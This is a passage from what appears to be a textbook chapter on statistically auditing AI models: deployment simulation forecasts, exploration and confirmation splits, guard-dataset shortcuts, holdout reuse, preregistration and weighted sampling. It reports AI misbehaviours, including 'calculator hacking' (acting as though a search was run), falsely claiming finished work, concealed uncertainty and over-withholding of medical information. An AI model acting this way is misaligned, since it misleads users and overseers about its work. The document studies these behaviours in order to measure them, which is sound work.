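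The simulation was closer to the real rate than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker support than it looks, because they selected those categories by their outcomes. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the categories that changed most, and nobody knows before a release which those will be.

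But the simulation can often show a developer that something is about to get worse, which a forecast of no change can't. The three updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 give 27 changes in real rates across the nine categories in the table. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the prompts gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts on 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 and 9 correct.

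OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a modest median error, a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might get a forecast of 7 or 15. Forecasts and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that distinguished common misbehaviours from rare ones would get a high correlation.

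The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This splits the error in any category into two factors:

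$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using an older model's conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies by the same model to the same kind of conversation, so it would be close to 1 in a faithful simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the simulated replies came from software that differed from the live product's, a fault they have since corrected.

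Calculator hacking was also the only new misbehaviour that the audit step could have caught. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Two harassment rates for one model

OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5 on both challenging and representative prompts. On the challenging prompts, the model scored 0.822 for harassment, so about 18% of its outputs were unsafe. For the representative prompts, drawn from GPT-5.4's traffic and replayed as described above, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The rate on the challenging prompts was about 320 times as high.

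Both numbers are correct, but the 18% is the failure rate on conversations that earlier models had difficulty with, while the 0.056% is the rate across all the sampled traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with harassment. If a share $q$ of all turns were as hard as the challenging prompts, those turns alone would produce failures in $0.178\,q$ of all turns. This can't be more than the total of 0.00056, so $q$ is at most about 0.3%.

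A developer needs the challenging prompts to check whether training has fixed the hard cases. A thousand of them would produce about 180 failures to study, while a random sample of traffic would need about 320,000 turns to produce as many. The representative prompts are better for someone who wants to estimate how much harassment users will encounter, or whether sexual content is the bigger problem.

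The ratio of 320 does not work as a conversion factor because the ratio varies widely by topic. For GPT-5.4, it is about 330 for harassment, 1,200 for violence and 60 for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing it is zero, because the model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts but still failed 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in real use. The ratio depends on how hard the chosen prompts are and how often users raise the topic, and neither can be inferred from the other.

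Newer models should also look safer than they are on the challenging prompts, because those prompts were chosen after older models failed on them. The published scores don't show this clearly. GPT-5.2 looked safer than GPT-5.1 in all eight categories where the score changed, but in real traffic three of the eight got worse, one of them barely. The simulation predicted the same eight improvements and was wrong about the same three, even though its prompts weren't chosen for past failures, so selection may not explain the errors. GPT-5.1 had also looked less safe than GPT-5 in all eight categories, which is the opposite of what selection should produce.

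Judges can also affect these scores. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than GPT-5.4 on the challenging prompts for hate, scoring 0.868 compared with 0.943. OpenAI investigated and traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### Simulation in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI first published such forecasts in March, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which is 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later found 63.4 per 100,000 in real traffic. Their improved simulation predicted 36.5, so it was less accurate for harassment than the original forecast.

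OpenAI never properly checked its 0.056% estimate for GPT-5.5 against real use, so the estimate's error is unknown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation so much by July that it could no longer fairly compare GPT-5.5's real rates with the April estimates. It hopes to make this comparison for future models.

The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship, was 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, compared with April's forecast of 56 for GPT-5.5. Most of this apparent sixfold improvement must come from the change in method, because when OpenAI ran the new simulation on both models, it found about the same amount of disallowed content on average, and harassment was not among the significant changes. The challenging prompts have the same problem. GPT-5.5's score for hate rose from 0.868 in April to 1.000 in July, after OpenAI had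 merged the hate and harassment tests. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that readers often can't tell whether a score is good, especially when changes of method make it incompatible with earlier cards.

Comparing one simulation with another is a sensible fix, because if the simulation understates both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. It doesn't cancel if the simulation misrepresents one model more than the other, which could happen if only one of them had a habit like calculator hacking. OpenAI reports two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed significantly by chance.

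Replaying the work of an AI agent is harder, because its next step may be to edit a file or send a network request. Giving an unreleased model real access could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. To guide it, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. To check the realism, they showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the third model could not tell the sessions apart.

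OpenAI applied this kind of test to its next flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These internal tasks may not resemble what customers ask an agent to do.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

An auditor without access to the company's logs can sample prompts from public ones. WildChat holds about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting rates differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based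 on OpenAI's own recent conversations. Using the WildChat results to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to catch a developer whose published rate is half the true one.

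The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. WildChat contains little relevant data for these categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Most outside auditors also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge used to detect deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

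They also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to check each reply for any kind of misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, which is surprising because WildChat prompts come from everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday failures may reveal a general tendency towards unsafe behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination.

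An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is an OpenAI model too. How well the collection predicts the behaviour of other companies' models in use is still unknown, because all the real traffic behind the accuracy figures came from ChatGPT and the WildChat users were talking to earlier OpenAI models.

### What a sample of traffic leaves out

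The old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, and users wrote their messages in response to those replies. The simulation regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't show where a new model might have led the conversation. This seems to have mattered little between neighbouring GPT-5 versions. The source of the conversations never accounted for more than about a 2.5-fold error, and preliminary experiments with longer simulations didn't improve the estimates. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities.

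Traffic also drifts while a model is deployed. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers sampled from long periods to smooth out seasonal variation, but they now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

Some people are missing from the logs or underrepresented in them. Users who withhold permission or choose Temporary Chat may have the most sensitive questions. Someone who asks about suicide, gets a useless refusal and closes the account leaves only one conversation, and others never ask because they assume the model won't help. Sampling more of the recorded conversations can't correct for this.

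When real failures are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as in Illustration 3. The judge flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for self-harm violations, and more than half of those flags would be false if it wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 50,000. The check after release wouldn't reveal this, because the same judge scores the simulated and the real replies, so the check tests how well the simulation predicts what the judge will flag. Removing personal details from the prefixes may also add errors. OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricates facts more often than GPT-5.4, but the company believes its de-identification software may have caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

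Finally, a sample can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in it. If $n$ independent replies contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, or 0.003% for 100,000 replies. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour that nobody foresaw has to be more common than that to be found, because someone has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They found none in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, but a behaviour would have to occur about once in 35,000 replies for them to be confident of seeing it at least ten times.

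A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Auditors can detect rarer failures by sampling risky-looking conversations more heavily and then weighting the results, but only if some recorded conversation would trigger those failures.

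## Searching on one set of prompts and testing on another

When a failure is too rare to appear in a sample of traffic, people usually find it by looking for it. An auditor can use one pool of probes both to search for such failures and to measure them if she splits the pool before running any probes, with one part for searching and the other for measuring, much as brain-imaging researchers split their scans.

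1. *Divide the probes.* She assigns them at random to an exploration set and a confirmation set, keeping related probes together.
2. *Search the exploration set.* Anything goes here. She can read every transcript, reword prompts, follow hunches and drop whatever isn't working.
3. *Write each suspicion as a testable rule.* "The model is careless with children's doses" is too loose. "When the user gives a child's weight in pounds, the model treats it as kilograms" tells a stranger which prompts to use and what to count.
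4. *Fix the judge and the threshold.* The threshold is the result that would count as confirmation.
5. *Run the confirmation set once.* She reports the result for every suspicion, including those that didn't hold up.

The last step needs enough prompts to detect a higher failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 5% of medical prompts, and she suspects that it fails on 10% of those that match her rule. About 150 matching prompts would give her an 80% chance of confirming this in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If she has ten suspicions and tests each at the 0.5% level instead, she needs about 265 matching prompts for each. The failure rate from the exploration set is probably inflated, so she shouldn't use it to decide how many prompts she needs.

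### A search for side effects

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to find out what else changes when developers alter a model. It covers three alterations to small Llama models: distillation, which trained a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1; knowledge editing, which rewrote ten facts directly in a model's weights; and unlearning, which trained a model to forget Harry Potter.

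Their prompts came from three collections: statements about personality and values, the questions in TruthfulQA, and sentence openings from Wikipedia. They sorted these into 200 groups, mostly by topic, and set aside half of each group for exploration. GPT-5 read 20 responses from the original model and 20 from the altered one, all to prompts in the exploration half, and wrote one hypothesis about how they differed. One hypothesis about the edited model was that it described entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union.

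A different language model tested each hypothesis on the held-out prompts. It read the hypothesis and one response at a time, without being told which model had written the response, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the response matched the hypothesis's description of the original model. If a hypothesis is worthless, both models' responses should get similar scores. Pope and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two models as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and used a rank test to get a p-value.

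Testing 135 hypotheses at the 5% level would let about seven through even if none were true. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false discoveries among the hypotheses it accepts. It puts the $M$ p-values in order from the smallest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $i$ hypotheses. With $q = 0.05$ and independent tests, on average no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses are false. For a single hypothesis out of 135 to pass alone, its p-value must be below 0.0004. If 108 pass, the weakest of them needs only 0.04.

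The table shows how many hypotheses survived, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Personality and values (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Scored responses per hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 120 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 200 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 400 |

GPT-5 described a difference for all 135 groups, but none was confirmed, even though the unlearning tests used the most responses and were therefore the most sensitive. This result is the best argument for a confirmation set, because an auditor who stopped after the search would have had 135 findings to report.

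The search also found behavior that nobody would have listed in advance. The edited model kept mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edited facts was about Tirana, the Albanian capital. A conventional test that compared the models' yes-or-no answers to the personality statements had shown almost no change.

Pope and colleagues checked that the procedure finds real differences by instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then searching for the difference using prompts about the other 35. In all four runs for every persona, at least one surviving hypothesis described the persona correctly. However, the procedure is based on typical responses, so it can easily miss a rare failure.

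A surviving hypothesis helps to tell the two models apart, but it may combine several claims, some of which may be wrong. The average AUC of the survivors is also too high, for the reason Yarkoni gave about small brain studies. In the unlearning tests on sentence openings, the survivors averaged 0.588 and the weakest averaged 0.569. With 400 responses the standard error is about 0.03, so a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.56 passes only if chance raises its measured AUC. A team that wants to estimate the size of an effect needs a third set of prompts, or it must report the AUC of every hypothesis it tested.

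### What must stay on one side of the split

A random split works only if the test prompts are unrelated, and they seldom are. AIR-Bench's prompts, for example, come in groups of three near-duplicates. If an auditor randomly splits the prompts in half, about three-quarters of these groups will have members on both sides. She may then "confirm" a failure on a near-duplicate of the prompt where she found it.

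Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues collected between 20 and 100 responses to each, and kept all the responses to a question in the same set. They also tested the surviving hypotheses on prompts from other groups. For distillation and the personality statements, the average AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.686, so most of the difference carried over to other topics.

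In agent tests, tools are a less obvious link between the two sets of prompts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined data sets for testing guards, the systems that approve or block an agent's actions. One data set has 1,220 steps from four domains, with each step labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers built a deliberately crude rule that looks up the tool's name and returns the label that tool usually had in the training data, ignoring what the agent was asked to do and what it is doing with the tool.

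They first split the data into five parts, keeping all the steps of one interaction together, which is more careful than a random split. The rule scored an F1 of 0.901. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are unsafe with the share of unsafe steps that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. When they held out a whole domain at a time, the score fell to 0.495, compared with 0.448 for flagging every step as unsafe.

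Of the 51 tool names, 40 appear with only one label, so the name alone is often enough to predict the label. But only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain. For the rest, the rule had no entry to look up and defaulted to the more common label. A guard could therefore have scored high on the five-part split without understanding the agent's actions, though this doesn't prove that any real guard relies on tool names.

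An auditor should therefore hold out whole groups of the kind she wants her claim to generalize to. If her claim is about tools that are new to the model, she must hold out whole tools, and if it is about new customers, whole customers. This makes the sample smaller. Four domains count as only four families, however many steps they contain, so the 0.495 is a rough figure.

Holding out families can't remove a clue that all of them share. In LinuxArena, a collection of agent sessions on live software systems, only 576 of the 918 sessions with commands were distinct. After removing the duplicates, Demirkiran and Ernstberger could separate attacks from honest sessions quite well by average command length alone (an AUC of 0.910). They also trained a simple text classifier on nine of the ten environments and tested it on the tenth, and it scored at least 0.900 every time. The clue apparently came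 from how the sessions were collected, so no split of the same collection would have exposed it.

The unit of counting also affects the score. In another of the data sets, harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7. A published guard had an F1 of 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did.

### How repeated use wears out a confirmation set

Pope and colleagues tested one hypothesis on each confirmation set. Few teams do this, and a confirmation set becomes less useful as a team tests more hypotheses on it, even if nobody looks at the prompts.

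Suppose a team wants to predict which prompts a model will fail on, and it has 500 prompts for exploration and 500 for confirmation. It tries 100 predictors that each guess at random on every prompt. The team scores each predictor on the confirmation set, reverses those that score below 50%, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined predictor will score about 64% on the confirmation set, more than six standard errors above chance. It will score 50% on new prompts, because the team has fitted it to the confirmation set, using only the 100 scores.

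*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits this damage by controlling the team's access to the confirmation set.

1. The team submits a question whose answer is an average, such as the accuracy of a predictor.
2. The algorithm computes the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the one from the exploration set. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
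4. If they differ by more, it returns the answer from the confirmation set with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold so that the team can't work out the hidden answer from the result.

With a threshold of 10 percentage points and noise of about half a point, the team in the earlier example would get back the exploration score, which it already had, for all but a few of the 100 useless predictors. A majority vote built on those scores would reach 64% on the exploration set and about 50% on the confirmation set. That gap exceeds the threshold, so the team would very probably see a figure near 50% and learn that its predictor was worthless.

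The formal guarantee comes from differential privacy, a property first developed to protect individuals in databases. It means that replacing any one confirmation prompt would change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the answers can't depend much on the quirks of particular prompts. For Thresholdout,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n},$$

where $B$ is the budget, $\sigma$ the noise and $n$ the number of confirmation prompts. With a budget of ten, noise of 0.005 and 500 prompts, $\varepsilon$ is 8, which allows a factor of about 3,000 and so promises next to nothing. With 50,000 prompts it is 0.08, which allows a change of about 8%. The method may work better in practice than the guarantee requires, but most hand-written test sets are too small to rely on the guarantee itself.

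*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the confirmation set's size. It proposes its own protected holdout for a wider range of hypotheses, and suggests that scientists form hypotheses on an exploration set and use the holdout only to confirm them before publication.

Auditors can often draw prompts from a log or a generator. They can then use each confirmation set once, move it to the exploration set and draw a new one. They need to ration only sets that are expensive to replace, such as scenarios written by specialists.

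### When the outcomes are predictions

A second set of data helps only if someone observes its outcomes rather than predicting them. A developer might want to choose, for each type of user, the system prompt that leads the fewest people to act on dangerous advice. Each past user got only one system prompt, so the developer fits a model to the records and predicts what would have happened under the others.

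*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting the records doesn't make such estimates reliable. In a version of the paper's simplest example, a setting can take any value from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily until the setting reaches 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly, because only 1% of the observations lie beyond the peak. But the line keeps rising, so the developer chooses a setting of 1, expects nearly the maximum benefit and gets none. A line fitted to a separate half of the data has the same error, so it also predicts nearly the maximum benefit at 1.

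Choosing a more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. Such models need regularization, which pulls uncertain estimates towards simpler patterns to avoid fitting noise. This too can produce the same error in both halves, and a search for the best option will tend to pick options that the error makes look better than they are.

Bastani and colleagues tested this on a simulation of refugee resettlement, where agencies assign people to one of 43 places, aiming for as many as possible to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could improve on a random one. The usual methods still produced estimated gains of around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% that researchers had published for real data. The real gains may not be zero, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes. But of 55 papers in *Management Science* that made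 this kind of claim, 53 evaluated their decisions with a fitted model.

Sample splitting works when the evaluation uses only observed outcomes, weighted by how likely each decision was. Auditors are usually in an even better position, because they can run the model on the confirmation prompts and see what it does.

The judge is a weakness of this method because its verdict only predicts what a careful human reader would decide. Any consistent error it makes will affect both sets of prompts, so people have to read some of the confirmation outputs. The blind test by Pope and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers knew which model had written each response. A poor judge could hide a real difference between the models in that test, but couldn't create a false one.

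### Registration and deviations

Readers have to trust that the auditor ran the confirmation set once and didn't change the rules afterwards, but registering the plan in advance gives them a record to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors record the questions, metrics and success criteria before they know the results. Betley and colleagues did this with their 48 extra questions on emergent misalignment, and OpenAI did it with its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

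Gringras (2026) is unusually open about how the plan for *IatroBench* changed once the work started, and prints the registered plan beside what was done. The study uses 60 scenarios to test whether six models withhold medical information that people need. Some scenarios are paired, with the same case presented once by a patient and once by a doctor. For the main scores, Claude Opus 4.6 follows a detailed protocol written by a physician to rate the harm from omitted information from 0 to 4.

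| Subject | Registered plan | What was done |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Score all 3,600 responses of the main run; exclude pilot data | 245 main-run responses and 540 pilot responses |
| System prompt | None | One generic sentence |
| Do models omit important information? | Test averages per scenario, without empty responses | Tested single responses, with empty ones given the worst score |
| Do patients get less than doctors? | One test per model | Those tests, plus one for five models together |
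| Are there two distinct causes of omission? | Permutation test | Description only |
| Does the scoring agree with physicians? | Revise the protocol if agreement is low | Not checked |

The generic sentence probably made little difference. The change to the first test affected one verdict. All six models had significant omission harm in the analysis as run, but only five did in the registered version, where GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.08.

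The use of pilot data is more serious. Gringras had chosen scenarios partly by how models behaved in pilots, keeping those that set off cautious behaviour in at least four models, so the plan excluded pilot results to guard against circular selection. The table lists the tests for the other five hypotheses as identical to the plan, but the changes to the data apply to them too. Registration still did some good for these hypotheses, since Gringras reported finding no support for the prediction that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors.

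The missing check on the scoring matters because the main result depends on the scorer. Patients' responses had more omission harm than doctors' by 0.38 points when Opus scored them and by 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. With GPT-5.2 as judge, on a smaller sample, the gap was 0.07 and could have been due to chance. For Opus's own responses, the gap was 0.65 when Opus scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. Two physicians scored 100 responses, but only seven of those also had scores under the detailed protocol. On these seven, the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00, compared with 1.43 under the protocol, though they used Gemini's simpler scoring instructions. An auditor who could pick the judge after seeing such figures could therefore choose whether to report a large gap or a small one.

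Registration made these changes visible but didn't prevent any of them. In this case the author compared the plan with the paper for the reader. When an author doesn't, someone else has to do it line by line. The auditor should also keep all her records. Gringras no longer has the full records for the 245 main-run scores, so outsiders can't recompute several of the results.

Prompts can be fixed in advance without being preregistered. For a later experiment, Demirkiran and Ernstberger selected 64 steps before running any guard on the edited versions of those steps. They call this set "frozen" but warn that it wasn't preregistered, because they had already inspected the labels and earlier guard outputs.

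### Who holds the probes

A confirmation set also stops working once the developer trains on it, which can happen without any intent to cheat. When an auditor tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer may log her prompts and later use material from those logs as training data.

Brundage and colleagues say that companies should commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test inputs or the model's outputs without the auditor's explicit consent. They also suggest that auditors consider adding canary data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. In fields such as biosecurity, another reason for secrecy is that the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous.

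It makes sense for the auditor to give the company the exploration set, so that it can study and fix the failures, and to keep the confirmation set private. MLCommons does something similar with its practice and official prompts. But privacy isn't enough if the company can ask for a score whenever it likes, because each score can guide its next changes to the model, making the confirmation set a slightly less independent test. The auditor should limit the number of official runs or draw new prompts for each.

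Keeping the test prompts secret is unfair to the company, because it can't dispute a verdict on a prompt it hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before an audit report is final. The auditor could show the company the disputed prompts and then retire them, and let a second auditor, bound by the same rules, check the rest.

They also want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. This is compatible with registration if an auditor treats the surprise as a new suspicion and tests it on prompts she hasn't yet used.

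Outsiders can't easily verify a company's promise not to look at the test prompts. A canary may reveal that a model trained on the test itself, but not that an employee read them and wrote similar ones for training. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

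## Correcting for selection with weights and joint bounds

An auditor who expects most failures to come from a few topics can test those topics more heavily and still report an accurate overall rate. She must draw the prompts at random, using selection probabilities she sets and records, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose she has a list of 100,000 prompts from real use. Before running any of them, she rates 1,000 as risky, perhaps because they mention weapons or overdoses. She draws 500 prompts at random from the risky ones and 500 from the other 99,000. The model fails on 50 of the 500 risky prompts and on 1 of the 500 others.

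The raw failure rate is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%, which is far too high for the full list because half the sample came from the risky 1%. Each risky prompt had a 1 in 2 chance of being selected, so each one she tested stands for 2 on the list. Each of the others had a 1 in 198 chance and stands for 198. The weighted estimate is therefore 50 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 298 failures in 100,000 prompts, or about 0.30%.

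Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Let $N$ be the number of prompts on the list, $S$ the sample and $\pi_i$ the chance that prompt $i$ had of entering it. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model fails on prompt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Prompt $i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and gets weight $1/\pi_i$ when it does, so it contributes $y_i$ on average. Poor risk ratings make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

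### How one failure can dominate the estimate

The single low-risk failure accounts for two-thirds of the estimated failures (198 of 298). If the sample had included no low-risk failures, the estimate would be 0.10%, and if it had included two, the estimate would be 0.50%. The exact 95% confidence interval for 1 failure in 500 low-risk prompts is 0.005% to 1.1%. Even if we take the 10% rate among risky prompts as certain, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

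She would be worse off if she had seen no low-risk failures. If the model fails on 0.2% of the low-risk prompts, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The usual standard error then includes no uncertainty from those prompts. She would report a rate of 0.10%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, when the true rate is three times as high.

The table compares her design with two others that also use 1,000 prompts. It assumes true failure rates of 10% and 0.2% and treats the draws as independent. Standard errors are in percentage points.

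| Design | Risky prompts | Other prompts | Standard error, whole list | Standard error, risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 500 | 500 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 990 | 0.17 | about 9.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 64 | 936 | 0.15 | 3.8 |

Her design gives the best figure for the risky prompts but the worst for the whole list. Most of the failures are among the low-risk prompts, and she tested only about half as many of those as a simple random sample would have. The last row follows Jerzy Neyman's rule, which samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, here $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Under this rule, she would still test risky prompts at about six times their share of the list. To use it, she would have to guess the failure rates in advance, from a pilot or an earlier audit.

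Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, gives a quick check for uneven weights, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

With 500 weights of 2 and 500 of 198, this is about 510, roughly half the number of prompts she ran. The formula doesn't use the outcomes, so it is only a rule of thumb. The standard errors in the table suggest that her design was about as precise as 760 random prompts. The chapter also describes capping large weights, which reduces the variance but adds bias. Capping the weights of 198 at 100 would lower her estimate from 0.30% to 0.20% without any change in the model.

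### Using earlier results to choose the next prompt

The auditor can also change each prompt's chance of selection as results come in. In 2021 Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed *active testing*, in which a second model, called the surrogate, predicts where the tested model will go wrong. The higher a prompt's predicted error, the more likely the auditor is to draw it, and she can update the predictions after each result.

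A plain average of the results would overstate the failure rate, because the draws favour prompts on which the surrogate expects trouble. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a correction called the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. Suppose the auditor makes $M$ draws from $N$ prompts without repeating any. Let $q_m$ be the probability with which she picked the prompt at draw $m$, and $y_m$ its result. There are $N-m+1$ prompts left at that draw, so if all of them were equally likely, each would have a chance of $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The estimate is

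$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,y_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

A prompt drawn with the same probability as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 1. When the list is much longer than the sample, a prompt drawn with ten times that probability gets a weight of about 0.1, and one drawn with a tenth of it gets a weight of about 10.

Earlier failures influence later draws, but this doesn't make the selection circular, because the failures change only the probability of drawing a prompt, which the auditor records before she sees that prompt's result. The draws must still be random. If she always took the prompt that looked worst, the others would have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

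Farquhar and colleagues developed the correction for training, where it doesn't always help. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that choosing difficult examples raises the measured error while overfitting lowers it, so the two biases partly cancel. An auditor tests a finished model that she hasn't fitted to her prompts, so overfitting doesn't offset the selection bias.

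Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and didn't update it afterwards. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification data sets, active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling.

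The method did badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate on sentences from film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 sentences on which the model was most confidently "wrong" had incorrect labels. A method that selects surprising results will also select mistakes in the answer key. Removing 136 high-error sentences solved the problem, but about a third of them had correct labels. An auditor who did the same would delete real failures along with the judge's mistakes.

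Berrada and colleagues also propose estimating the error from a single audit by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and it can't account for a heavily weighted failure that the audit hasn't found, such as the low-risk failure that the auditor above had a 37% chance of missing.

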